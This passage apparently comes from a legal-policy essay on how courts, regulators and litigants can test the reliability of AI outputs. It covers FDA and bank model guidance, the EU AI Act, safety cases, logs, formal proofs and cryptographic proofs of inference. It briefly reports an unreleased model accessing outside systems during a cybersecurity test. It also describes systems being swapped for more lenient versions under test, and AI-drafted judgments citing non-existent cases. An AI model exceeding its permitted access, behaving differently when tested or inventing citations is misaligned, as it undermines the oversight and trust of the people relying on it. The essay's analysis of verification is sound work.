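Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, examined the internal workings of three open-weight models. They found one signal that tracked whether an answer was likely to be right and a separate signal behind the model's stated confidence. Calibration got worse when a model had to reason through the problem and state its confidence at the same time. Adjusting the stated confidence to match the signal for correctness made it much better calibrated. A court could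 not do this with a commercial model whose inner workings are secret.

Without such access, an opponent can still ask for the exact prompt, the model version and the results of every run. Otherwise, a party that asked the model five times and got 60, 70, 75, 80 and 95 percent could report only the 95. Even if the runs agree, the figure may be wrong, because a model can be consistently overconfident. The party relying on "90 percent" should have to produce test results showing that the model was right about nine times in ten when it gave that figure on similar questions with the same prompt, and those results would be the real evidence.

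### People make up reasons too

Defenders of these explanations can argue that people explain their own decisions no better. A judge may form an impression of a case first and find the legal reasons afterwards, and an expert may be unable to say what made an X-ray look suspicious. Courts still accept the reasons they give, because others can assess those reasons on their merits. On this view, a reason must be good enough to support the decision but need not have caused it. The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt similarly reads data protection law as requiring a justification of the decision rather than an account of the mechanism.

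The reply works when the reasons establish the conclusion by themselves. If a model writes that a claim is too late because the contract ended in 2015 and the time limit is six years, the opponent can check the date, the limit and the subtraction. It makes no difference whether the model reached its answer that way. The same is true of a mathematical proof, or of a legal argument that an appeal court considers afresh. How to check a generated claim against its sources is a separate problem.

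It fails when the legal question is what actually caused the decision. An employer that rejects a woman because of her sex has discriminated, even if a gap in her experience would have justified rejecting her.

The reply also fails when the stated reason could support either result. Many philosophers would defend GPT-5.2's principle of not taking active measures, and anyone who judged the first answer on its merits might well have accepted it. The problem appeared only when the researchers changed the sexes and the choice no longer followed the principle. Many official decisions are like this. A parole board can nearly always find something in a long file to support release and something to support refusal, so a good reason does not show that the board would apply it to the next prisoner.

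People who give reasons also face consequences that software does not. Bordt and colleagues note that we come to trust experts over many exchanges, in which they would lose our trust if they gave a false explanation. A witness can be cross-examined and prosecuted for perjury. A rejected applicant who gets one automated letter has no such history with the lender and may never contact it again.

A model's stated reasons are easier to test than a judge's. An opponent with access to the same version of the model can change the defendant's race in the input, rerun the case in minutes, and repeat the test often enough to rule out chance. A judge can't forget a case and decide it again with that one fact changed. It is therefore reasonable to hold a model's reasons to a higher standard than a judge's.

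## What evidence do regulators accept that a model is reliable?

A defendant or rejected applicant can usually test a model, if at all, only after it has produced a result about them. A regulator can demand the company's data and set conditions before anyone uses the model, and it can reverse its decision if later results are bad. A court has to decide what one output proves, but a regulator decides whether a company may use a model on thousands of people, so it can accept some wrong results if they are rare enough.

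The company still normally designs the tests, runs them and writes the report. A regulator has much better access than a litigant, but less reason to look for the mistake that affected a particular person.

### The FDA's draft framework for drugs

Henderson reports in *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development* that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) says it received more than 500 drug applications with AI components between 2016 and 2023. FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) proposes seven steps for judging whether an AI model is credible. It covers models that produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, but not models that companies use to discover drugs. The document is still a draft, although the comment period closed in April 2025, and even a final version would only make recommendations.

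Under the framework, a model is credible only for a particular context of use, meaning its role in answering a specific question. In one hypothetical FDA example, Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed under observation for 24 hours after a dose. The sponsor, the company responsible for the trial, now wants to use an AI model to identify low-risk participants who can go home.

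Step 1 is to define the question of interest, in this case which participants are low risk and do not need inpatient monitoring. Step 2 is to define the context of use. The model will predict each participant's risk from baseline characteristics and laboratory results, and that prediction will be the only basis for deciding who goes home.

Step 3 is to assess model risk, which combines model influence (how much the model's output counts compared with other evidence) and decision consequence (how serious a wrong decision would be). Both are high for Drug A, so the model risk is high. In the FDA's other example, a model inspects pictures of vials of Drug B to check that each contains the right amount. A wrong amount could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is again high. But staff also measure a sample of vials from every batch, so the model's influence is low and the overall risk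 is medium.

The judge in Loomis could say after sentencing that the COMPAS score had made no difference. A sponsor that follows the FDA's steps must instead state the model's influence beforehand, and must provide stronger evidence when that influence is greater.

The FDA's examples stop at step 3 because the right tests depend on the drug, so the details of the remaining steps here are invented. In step 4, the sponsor writes a plan to establish the model's credibility and ideally discusses it with the FDA before running any tests. The plan describes the model, its training data and the performance measures, with a confidence interval for each estimate. The test data should be independent of the data used to develop the model, for example by coming from a different trial. If a doctor will review the model's predictions, the sponsor should test the doctor and the model together. For Drug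 A, the sponsor might promise to use the model only if the tests show it misses at most 5 percent of the people who have the reaction.

The sponsor carries out the plan in step 5 and reports the results in step 6, including any departures from the plan. If the sponsor left out eight participants with incomplete laboratory results, it should disclose this in the report, because the model may do badly on such people. Step 7 is to decide whether the model is adequate. If it is not, the sponsor can reduce the model's influence by adding other evidence, test it more rigorously or add training data, introduce safeguards, try another modeling approach, or abandon or narrow the proposed use. For example, it could send participants home only if a doctor also judges them to be low risk.

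Agreeing on the plan in advance makes it harder for the sponsor to choose a test afterwards that favors its model. But in some cases, the sponsor may keep the finished report and show it to the FDA only on request, for instance during an inspection.

### How many patients would the test need?

By the rule of three, supporting a miss rate of at most 5 percent takes about 60 reactions with no misses. The exact number is 59. Only participants who had the reaction count toward this total, and if 2 percent of participants have it, the sponsor needs data on about 2,950 people. A single miss raises the requirement considerably:

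| Reactions the model missed | Reactions needed | Participants needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 2,950 |
| 1 | 93 | 4,650 |
| 2 | 124 | 6,200 |

The first trials of a drug in humans often have fewer than 100 participants, so the sponsor might have to pool many trials or make a weaker claim. The sponsor should also report how many people the model would send home, because a model that labels everybody high risk never misses a reaction but is useless.

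Now suppose that the test included 59 reactions and the model caught them all. Six were in people with impaired kidneys. Catching six out of six is compatible with a miss rate as high as 39 percent in that group, so the test says little about them. Suppose the true miss rate is 20 percent for people with impaired kidneys and 1 percent for everyone else:

| Share of reactions in people with impaired kidneys | Overall miss rate |
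|---|---|
| 10% (as in the test) | 2.9% |
| 50% (new trial with older participants) | 10.5% |

The model is the same in both rows, and the sponsor did the calculation correctly, but in the new trial the miss rate is more than twice the promised maximum. To support the 5 percent claim for people with impaired kidneys, the sponsor would need at least 59 reactions from that group. A larger test on the original population would not solve the problem. The FDA calls a difference between the development data and the data a model receives in use "data drift", and wants sponsors to explain why their test data apply to the proposed use.

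Monitoring the new trial might reveal the problem, but using the model means the sponsor observes less than in the earlier trials, when staff watched everyone for 24 hours. Participants who go home may have milder reactions that nobody records. The sponsor could keep a random sample of low-risk participants in the clinic to check how often the model is wrong.

### Medical devices that change after approval

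A test result applies to the version of the model that the company tested. Medical device makers often want to retrain their software after it goes on sale, and a full review of every update would be slow. In 2022 Congress therefore let the FDA approve some changes in advance. The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), explains what a manufacturer should submit.

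The plan has three parts, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025). The manufacturer lists the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop, validate and introduce each one, and assesses their benefits and risks, including bias. In the FDA's earlier version of the guidance, the second part covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. The manufacturer can then make the listed changes without another submission, but it needs a new one for changes outside the plan and for most changes to the plan itself.

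Suppose a program flags possible strokes on brain scans. Its plan might let the manufacturer retrain it on images from new brands of scanner, as long as the new version does at least as well as the old one on reserved test scans. The manufacturer could not use the plan to make the program diagnose tumors, because the device has to keep its intended use.

One weakness is that a manufacturer could keep retraining until a version passes. If each substandard version has a 5 percent chance of passing and the results are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. A good plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or require new test data.

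Updates can also be local, so two hospitals might run different versions of a device under the same approval. A patient who thinks the software missed her stroke needs to know which version analyzed her scan. Drug sponsors do not yet have an equivalent plan, as Henderson points out, so they cannot assume that approval of one version of a model covers the next.

### How banks check their own models

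In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued SR 11-7, which was the main US guidance on bank models for 15 years. On April 17, 2026, they and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also known as SR 26-2. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

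The new guidance keeps SR 11-7's idea of "effective challenge", in which experts criticize a model. These experts need technical knowledge, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the bank to get the model changed. Effective challenge is the closest thing in banking to cross-examination, but the experts usually work for the bank.

Under SR 11-7, validators were generally not supposed to have built the model, use it, or have a stake in the result. The agencies now put more emphasis on how rigorous the review is than on the reviewers' place in the organization, though they still mention conflicts of interest between the teams that develop and validate models. Banks generally validate a model before first using it, but may use an unvalidated one if they have an urgent business need and take extra precautions.

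Validation includes checking that the model's design makes sense, which the agencies call conceptual soundness. They accept that for models that are hard to analyze theoretically, interpretability measures or comparisons with other models may be more practical. A bank that buys a model may never see its code, but it should still learn how the model works and check its results.

Outcomes analysis compares the model's forecasts with what happened. Suppose a model predicts that 200 of 10,000 borrowers will default, and 300 do. A recession hits many borrowers at once, so the extra 100 defaults do not necessarily mean the forecast was wrong. They would be strong evidence of that if defaults were independent, because chance alone would then typically move the total by only about 14. The bank should check whether its other models also underestimated defaults in the same period.

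This analysis can miss errors that matter to applicants. A model might overestimate one group's risk and underestimate another's, and the errors could cancel out in the total. The bank also never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. It could find out by lending to a small random sample of them, but it would have to bear the losses. It has little financial reason to do so because a wrongly refused applicant may cost it almost nothing, and the agencies define model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences".

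The new guidance also creates only weak obligations. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and a bank will not face supervisory criticism merely for failing to follow it. Supervisors can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or violations of law. This flexibility makes sense for a small bank with simple models, but at a large bank it weakens a supervisor's main advantage over a litigant, which is the ability to demand a missing test before anyone suffers harm.

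The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because the agencies consider them new and rapidly evolving. Banks must decide for themselves how to control them, though the agencies plan to ask for information about them, according to the consultancy KPMG (2026).

### When a provider assesses itself under the AI Act

The EU has postponed the AI Act's binding requirements for high-risk systems. The digital omnibus that postponed them became law on July 27, 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The requirements will now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as credit and employment, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says the delay was partly meant to give companies time to get the technical standards they need to comply.

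Once the requirements apply, a provider, usually the system's developer, must prepare technical documentation before putting the system on the market and keep it for ten years. The documentation must cover the system's purpose, design, training data, test results and known limitations. The system must also automatically log events while it runs. Providers and the organizations that use the system generally have to keep the logs they control for at least six months. An applicant who discovers a problem a year after a refusal and wants to contest the decision may find that the log no longer exists.

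The provider then has to show that the system meets the requirements, a process the Act calls conformity assessment. For most stand-alone systems, including credit scoring, the provider does this itself, and no outside body has to test the system. The provider checks its own quality management and documentation, signs a declaration and adds the CE mark.

The rules are stricter for some biometric systems, such as face recognition. The provider may assess such a system itself only if it has fully applied official standards or specifications. Otherwise, an independent organization called a notified body must assess the system, or a public authority if the police or immigration services will use it. AI in a regulated product goes through the assessment that already applies to the product. A provider can decide that a system in a listed area isn't high-risk, for example because it performs only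 a narrow procedural task. The provider must document this judgment and cannot use the exception for a system that profiles people.

Self-assessment is cheaper, and the provider knows its system best. But the provider's declaration shows only that it thinks it has complied, so an opponent should not treat the CE mark on a credit scoring system as independent evidence of accuracy. The documentation is more valuable. Authorities can demand it along with the training and test data and, in limited circumstances, the source code.

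A substantial change requires a new assessment, unless the system keeps learning and the provider specified the change in the original documentation. The FDA's plans for devices allow a similar exception.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Britain's nuclear industry was an early user. The method spread to offshore oil after an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. A public inquiry led by Lord Cullen recommended that operators submit safety cases to a regulator, and regulations in 1992 made this compulsory.

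A safety case starts with a main claim and divides it into smaller ones. For Drug A, the main claim might be that it is acceptably safe to let the model decide who goes home:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The model misses at most 5% of reactions | It caught all 59 reactions in the test | Few of them were in people with impaired kidneys |
| New participants resemble those in the test | The two groups have similar ages and laboratory results | A new clinic recruits older people |
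| The clinics use the version that the sponsor tested | Software records | Somebody installed an update after the test |
| People who react at home get help in time | A rehearsal of the emergency arrangements | Some participants live far from a hospital |

This format helps an opponent because it shows what each piece of evidence is supposed to prove, so she can challenge one claim without attacking the whole model. For example, if participants who live two hours from a hospital can go home, the last claim fails for them even if the miss rate is very low.

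OpenAI adopted safety cases in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). The company also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI had begun rewriting its safety rules in August, after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during a cybersecurity test.

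OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* assigns safeguard reviews to a group of the company's own leaders. Senior management can accept or reject the group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. An offshore operator also writes its own safety case, but a government regulator has to accept it. If no outside body can reject it, a safety case may still improve the company's decisions, but outsiders have less reason to rely on it.

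The main criticism of safety cases, which Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made in 2011, is that people whose task is to show that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is, and find it. The British military aircraft Nimrod XV230 had a safety case when it caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the case had assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway, since it had flown for decades. They missed the danger that probably destroyed it, fuel leaking near a hot pipe.

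Leveson's remedy is to make engineers look for ways the system could be unsafe. Haddon-Cave suggested calling the documents "risk cases" to encourage the same attitude. In eliminative argumentation, the people making a claim list every reason they can find to doubt it, then show what evidence removes each doubt. A company can also pay a separate team to write the opposing case.

Few experiments have tested how well these remedies work. The separate team looks the most promising because it succeeds by finding doubts that are hard to answer, whereas an author who has to list doubts can still choose easy ones. The team needs access to the model and the raw test results, and somebody other than the developer should decide whether the developer has answered its objections.

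### Who can challenge a finding that a model is reliable?

| Regime | Who tests the model | Who sees the results | Who may appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, drugs | Sponsor | FDA, sometimes only on request | Sponsor |
| FDA, devices | Manufacturer | FDA, with a summary for the public | Manufacturer |
| US bank guidance | Bank's staff or consultants | Bank and its examiners | Bank |
| EU AI Act | Provider, with a notified body for some systems | Authorities on request; users get instructions that state the system's accuracy | Provider; anyone may complain to an authority |
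| OpenAI's safety cases | OpenAI and any testers it invites | OpenAI decides | No outsider has a right to |

The company can usually appeal if a regulator decides that its model is not good enough. A patient or loan applicant has no comparable right to appeal if the regulator wrongly decides that it is. She can complain to an authority under the AI Act, but the authority does not have to reopen the decision about her. (Any right she has to reasons or a human review concerns that decision, not the regulator's view of the model.)

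Confidentiality makes it harder for someone contesting a model's output to use the regulator's work in their own case. In the United States, bank examination reports are generally confidential. Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA's approach to generative AI* (2026) reports that, for generative AI in medical devices, the FDA has proposed letting developers of the underlying models voluntarily give it information in confidence. This would help the FDA assess a device whose manufacturer doesn't know how the underlying model works, but a patient's lawyer still wouldn't see the information. The FDA could reduce this problem by publishing the number of cases tested, the errors in each group of patients and the version tested, none of which reveals how the model works.

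Even when a regulator has accepted a model, an opponent should find out what use it accepted. The draft note to Rule 707 would similarly have judges ask whether a model was validated in circumstances like those of the case. Suppose a hospital started using Drug A's model to decide which of its ordinary patients could go home after a dose. Clinical trials often exclude people with other serious illnesses, so the model could have passed every test the FDA wanted without ever having been tested on anyone like the patient suing the hospital.

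## Which forms of AI justification can an opponent check without trusting the producer?

Suppose a benefits agency's fraud detection model flags a woman's claim, and the agency stops her payments. Her file contains a payroll record for $900 in wages that she never reported, but the wages belong to somebody with the same name and a different date of birth. She also shares an address with another claimant, because her landlord rents out rooms. She needs a justification that leads her to the payroll record and lets her use what she finds to contest the decision, without having to take the agency's word for it.

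### A score she can add up

The agency might use a scorecard that gives 5 points for unreported wages, 3 for sharing an address with another claimant and 2 for a recent change of bank account. It flags every claim with at least 7 points, and the woman's has 8. Once she shows that the wages are not hers, her total falls to 3 and the agency has to remove the flag. She still has to trust that people with at least 7 points commit fraud more often than others, which she could check only with a validation study.

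A calculation can be easy to follow and still be wrong. Australia's Robodebt scheme spread a person's yearly income evenly across 26 fortnights and treated any gap between that average and the person's reported earnings as a sign of overpayment. A student who earned A$13,000 in half a year and claimed benefits in the other half would appear to have earned A$500 every fortnight. In 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful. Until then, many people had to find old payslips to disprove the alleged debts.

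The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that simple models are usually about as accurate as complex ones for records with meaningful features, such as age or income, although agencies often say that a simple model would catch less fraud. One of her examples is a short list of rules that was about as accurate as COMPAS for the Broward County defendants in ProPublica's data. It predicts a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offenses, and for anyone with more than three. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found in 2018 that a formula using only age and number of earlier convictions was right 67 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for COMPAS.

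One reply is that nothing predicts reoffending very well, so using a simple model sacrifices little accuracy. Fraud may be easier to predict, and even a small loss of accuracy can affect many people. If a simpler model wrongly flagged one more honest claimant in 100, an agency with a million honest claimants would accuse 10,000 more. Rudin also accepts that good simple models can be harder to build. But the agency, like a lender, should have to show how much accuracy a simpler model would lose, which it can do by running both kinds of model on the same past claims.

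Simplicity may not help people notice mistakes either. In a study published in 2021 by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Those who could see how the model worked were worse at spotting its large errors on unusual apartments, and the researchers suspected information overload was the reason. The benefits claimant is in a better position because she knows her own facts and has a strong reason to look for the mistake.

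### Running her own tests

If the model is too complex for her to add up the score herself, the agency could let her submit altered versions of her record. Suppose the flag disappears when she deletes the wages, but stays when she restores them and deletes the shared address. She then knows that the wages made the difference and which fact to dispute. A long record can take many tries. With 20 facts, there are 20 single changes and 190 pairs to test, and sometimes the flag disappears only when she changes two facts together.

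Outsiders with more resources can test for patterns across many people. In 2023 Lighthouse Reports and *Wired* published an investigation of a model that Rotterdam had used to choose welfare recipients for fraud checks. The model used 315 facts about each person. The journalists had obtained the model itself, so they did not need the city's explanation to find that being a woman, having children or struggling with Dutch could raise a person's score.

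A tester has to trust that the model she is testing is the one that flagged her. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected emissions tests and ran the engine more cleanly during them, and an agency could similarly connect its test page to a more lenient model. The agency could remove this doubt by depositing a copy of each version with a court or regulator before using it. Tests also show only how the model behaves, so a validation study is needed to measure how often it flags honest people.

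### A run she can repeat

A log shows her the exact input, model version, settings and output of the run that affected her. She can find the other person's date of birth in the input if the log contains the source data and not only "unreported wages: yes".

The agency could alter the log after she complains. To let her detect this, it can publish a hash of each entry on the day of the decision. A hash is a short code calculated from the entry's contents, and nobody can feasibly produce a different entry with the same hash. She calculates the hash of each entry she receives and compares it with the published one. This does not reveal runs that the agency never logged, such as two earlier ones that cleared her.

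Repeating the run is easy with a scorecard but harder with a large language model. Solberg explains in *Sable* (2026) that the usual arithmetic gives slightly different results depending on the low-level software and how the computer groups requests. These differences can change a word, which can alter all the text after it.

*FlashProve-Next* (2026) collects overhead figures for several ways around this. Trusted hardware, in which the chip produces evidence of which program it ran, reduces an H100 chip's output by 2.9 percent when it is busy and 15.4 percent when it handles one request at a time. The claimant then has to trust the chip's maker. Several parties can instead run the same calculation with software that always gives identical results. One such system needs only one honest party, but its software slows the calculation by 58 to 98 percent. A third method stores a 258-byte fingerprint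 of the model's internal values for every 32 tokens (words or parts of words). Anyone with the model can run it again and check the result against the fingerprint.

A successful rerun shows that the agency reported the model's output honestly, but not that the flag is correct, because the wrong payroll record will produce the same wrong flag every time.

### Claims linked to documents

A language model could write that a woman earned $900 at a restaurant in May and link the sentence to page 3 of the payroll file. She opens page 3 and sees somebody else's date of birth. Opening the linked page is the quickest way to catch a citation to the wrong person's record, and she can do it without the model or an expert.

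An opponent checking a cited document has to make sure that it exists, that it supports the sentence citing it, and that it is correct and about her. Lee (2026), in *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision*, describes a Quebec judgment that failed the first check. The judge had used AI to write it, and it cited cases that do not exist. The province's courts now let judges use such tools to find information in a specified set of sources, but not to assess evidence or draft reasons. Parties' filings also cite invented cases. According to AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), the lawyers and self-represented litigants responsible were most often using chatbots.

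A citation to a real document that does not support the sentence is harder to catch than a citation to an invented one. Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang checked four AI search engines in 2023 and found that about a quarter of the citations did not support the sentences they were attached to. Newer systems may do better, but the result shows why a reader has to open the cited source and check that it supports the sentence.

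Links also don't show which documents a model left out. The same file might contain a letter in which the restaurant denies ever employing her. An agency that relies on linked claims should give the claimant the whole file.

### Arguments whose premises she can deny

A structured argument sets out the premises and how each supports or attacks the conclusion, much as a safety case does. In 1995 Phan Minh Dung defined a simple version, consisting of a set of arguments and a list of which ones attack which. Under Dung's most cautious rule, one accepts every argument that no other argument attacks, rejects whatever those arguments attack, and repeats with the arguments that remain. Suppose an agency argues that a woman had unreported wages, and she replies that the wages belong to somebody else. Nothing attacks her reply, so the agency must drop the wages argument. If the agency answers that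 the date of birth is a typing error, this defeats her reply and restores the wages argument. If she then produces her birth certificate, that defeats the agency's answer, and the wages argument is rejected again.

Francesco Leofante and colleagues argued in a 2024 paper, *Contestable AI Needs Computational Argumentation*, that computational argumentation suits contestable AI because the system can revise its decision when somebody adds an argument. Gabriel Freedman and colleagues have built a version in which a language model writes arguments for and against a claim and gives each a strength from 0 to 1. A fixed formula then combines the strengths.

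Suppose the conclusion "this claim is fraudulent" starts at 0.5, the wages support it with strength 0.8 and the shared address with 0.4. One common formula first combines the supporting arguments:

1 − (1 − 0.8)(1 − 0.4) = 0.88

It then moves the conclusion's score 88% of the way from 0.5 to 1, giving 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.94. If the claimant defeats the wages argument, the score falls to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.70. She can check this arithmetic, but the 0.8 and 0.4 came from a language model, and the result is not a probability of fraud. The starting point or the formula seems wrong for this purpose, because a woman whose only suspicious feature is a shared address still scores 0.70.

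A Bayesian network requires numbers with a clearer meaning. It is a diagram of propositions joined by arrows, with a table for each proposition that gives its probability for every combination of the propositions pointing to it. In the simplest case, where the pieces of evidence are independent once one knows whether the claim is fraudulent, the network just multiplies the prior odds by a likelihood ratio for each piece. Suppose 2 percent of claims are fraudulent, the wages have a ratio of 40 and the shared address has a ratio of 5. The odds are 1/49 × 40 × 5, or about 4 to 1. The claimant can then deny one premise at a time:

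| What she shows | Probability of fraud |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% |
| The wages are not hers | 9% |
| The shared address is irrelevant, because she rents a room | 45% |
| Only 0.5 percent of claims are fraudulent | 50% |

If the agency stops payments at 75 percent, any one of these challenges would restore hers. The table also shows her which to try first. She cannot easily check the network's structure. It might leave out the possibility that the agency attached a record to the wrong file, and changing the existing numbers would not add it. So she should be able to add propositions as well as dispute existing ones.

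### Machine-checked proofs

A certificate accompanies an answer and lets anyone check a stated property of that answer by a fixed procedure. The strictest kind is a formal proof, which the producer writes in a language such as Lean. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the premises, so a reader who trusts the kernel does not have to trust the producer.

Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) shows how much formal proof checking can achieve. Axiom Math translated the classification of finite simple groups, a proof of roughly 15,000 pages by about 100 mathematicians, into 43.1 million lines of Lean. Its staff directed dozens of AI agents, and the work took 24 days. It uncovered problems in the published arguments that experts had missed for decades. Most were minor, such as typographical errors, but 34 were noteworthy. The most substantial concerned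 a result called the Unbalanced Group Theorem. According to Cook's *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (2026), the theorem is true but the published proof was wrong. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues took another route around the gap in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

Somebody still has to check that the formal statement means what people think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Axiom's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's author had not met anybody who claimed to have checked the hardest of them carefully. Of 290 OpenAI mathematics papers released with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. A formal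 proof may also differ from the written argument it accompanies, in which case it can be valid without supporting that argument. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that OpenAI's formal proof about fluid flow differs from the written one.

For the benefits claimant, a formal proof could show that if she earned $900 in May and did not report it, the regulations require her to repay a certain sum. This is useful because agencies do misapply their own rules. When Denis Merigoux and colleagues translated France's family benefit rules into a programming language for law in 2021, they found a bug in the official calculator. But the proof assumes that she earned $900 in May, so Lean would accept it even if those wages were the other person's.

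### Proofs that a model produced an output

Cryptography can certify that a particular model produced an output, rather than certifying the reasoning behind it. The agency publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the model's weights (its internal numbers) without revealing them. When the model flags a claim, the agency produces a proof that the committed model gives this output for this input. The claimant's adviser checks the proof with a public program. If it is a zero-knowledge proof, the adviser learns nothing about the weights except that they give this output for this input.

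These systems turn the model's calculation into a huge set of equations and use random challenges to test them all together. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a central method called sumcheck, which checks a claim about a sum of 2ⁿ terms in *n* short rounds, so a sum of about a billion terms takes 30 rounds. In each round the prover must answer an unpredictable challenge, and a false answer will almost certainly fail a later check.

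Costs have fallen quickly. These systems ran on different chips and make different guarantees, so the times are only roughly comparable:

| System | Model size (parameters) | What it proved | Time to prove | Size of proof | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion | One pass over 2,048 tokens | 803 seconds | Under 0.2 MB | Yes |
| Sable (November 2026) | 32 billion | A sequence of 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | 141 MB | No |
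| FlashProve (November 2026) | 400 billion | A 1,024-token request | About 9 seconds on average, in batches | 19 MB | Yes |

Anthropic presented FlashProve in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). The only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens (Constantin, *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, 2026). Proving still takes far more computing than running the model, with an overhead of 72 to 94 times for FlashProve (Pogorelec, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, 2026) and 41 to 50 times for Sable, according to Solberg. Even so, a Sable proof of 4,096 tokens costs only 6.4 cents. Ordinary processors can check a FlashProve proof in 17 seconds and a Sable proof in 19.

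*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) presents a method that takes less computation than proving the whole calculation. It reveals the values along a path through the network. Its proofs take 12 milliseconds to check, but checking only part of the calculation gives less assurance about the rest.

Many fraud models are much smaller than these language models, so cost should not be the main obstacle for the agency. The claimant's problem is what the proof covers. Sable and FlashProve both replace the original model with a version that uses only whole numbers and does not always agree with the original. Sable's version picks the same next token as the original at 86.3 percent of positions in a test text. If the agency decides claims with the original but runs the proof on the whole-number version, the certificate may describe a run that never happened.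 FlashProve also proves only one token by default, which might be enough for a "yes" or "no" flag but not for a page of reasons. It does not guarantee that its paper, formal proofs and running code all match.

Even a perfect proof would show only that the committed model flagged the record it received. The model could be wrong about half the people it flags, and the record would still contain somebody else's wages. The proof would help the claimant if she suspected that the agency had switched models or overruled a favorable result. It could also tie the decision about her to a version that somebody had tested, which an ordinary version number cannot do reliably.

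*zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a certificate closer to what the claimant needs, a proof that a committed model achieves a stated score on a given set of test inputs. Xia and colleagues report that for a model with 13 billion parameters, the main operations on one 512-token test took 131 seconds to prove. An auditor could choose past benefit claims with known outcomes and have the agency prove its model's score on them, without seeing the model. The claimant would then have to trust the auditor's choice of claims, but not the agency's account of the results.

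### When several systems agree

The agency might run two more models and announce that all three flagged the claim. Suppose 2 percent of claims are fraudulent, and each model flags 90 percent of fraudulent claims and 10 percent of honest ones. If the models err independently, all three will flag 72.9 percent (0.9³) of fraudulent claims and 0.1 percent (0.1³) of honest ones, a likelihood ratio of 729.

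Now suppose that 8 percent of honest claims contain a wrong payroll record that misleads all three models. Each model still flags 10 percent of honest claims, so its own error rate has not changed. But all three now flag about 8 percent of honest claims together, and the ratio falls to 72.9/8, or about 9:

| Result | Honest claims with this result | Likelihood ratio | Probability of fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
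| One model flags the claim | 10% | 9 | 16% |
| All three flag it, with independent errors | 0.1% | 729 | 94% |
| All three flag it, with 1% of honest claims misleading all of them | 1.1% | 68 | 58% |
| All three flag it, with 8% of honest claims misleading all of them | 8% | 9 | 16% |

In the last row, the extra models add almost nothing. An opponent can test for this by taking honest claims that one model wrongly flagged and counting how often another model wrongly flagged them too. That share would be about 10 percent if the errors were independent, but it is about 80 percent in the last row. Shared errors are common among language models. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared hundreds of models in 2025 and found that, on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Agreement is stronger evidence when the sources of information differ,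 for example when the restaurant's own staff list confirms what the payroll file suggests.

Systems may also fail to agree. The Canadian Press' *Building tool to help courts spot AI-generated evidence is 'challenging'* (2026) reports on a free tool that Maura Grossman of the University of Waterloo and colleagues are building for courts. It combines the results of several algorithms to judge whether an image or other item is AI-generated. Grossman has tried it twice on real cases, and both times the results conflicted too much to help, although the tool had seemed effective in the laboratory. This is partly because social media sites compress images and usually strip out their original metadata. Two attempts are too few to estimate an error rate, but they are a reason not to rely on the laboratory results. Reporting the disagreement was better than forcing a majority verdict, since compression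 could lead several algorithms to the same wrong answer. Grossman says even a working tool would need somebody who can testify about its conclusion.

### Who can afford the check?

| Form | What the claimant can see | A challenge that could change the result | What she must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score added by hand | Every fact and its points | Correct a fact and add again | That the points reflect real fraud |
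| Her own tests | How changes to her record affect the flag | Show that the flag depends on a false or improper fact | That she tested the model that flagged her |
| Logged run | The input, version and output | Find a wrong input, or get a different result from a rerun | That the log is complete |
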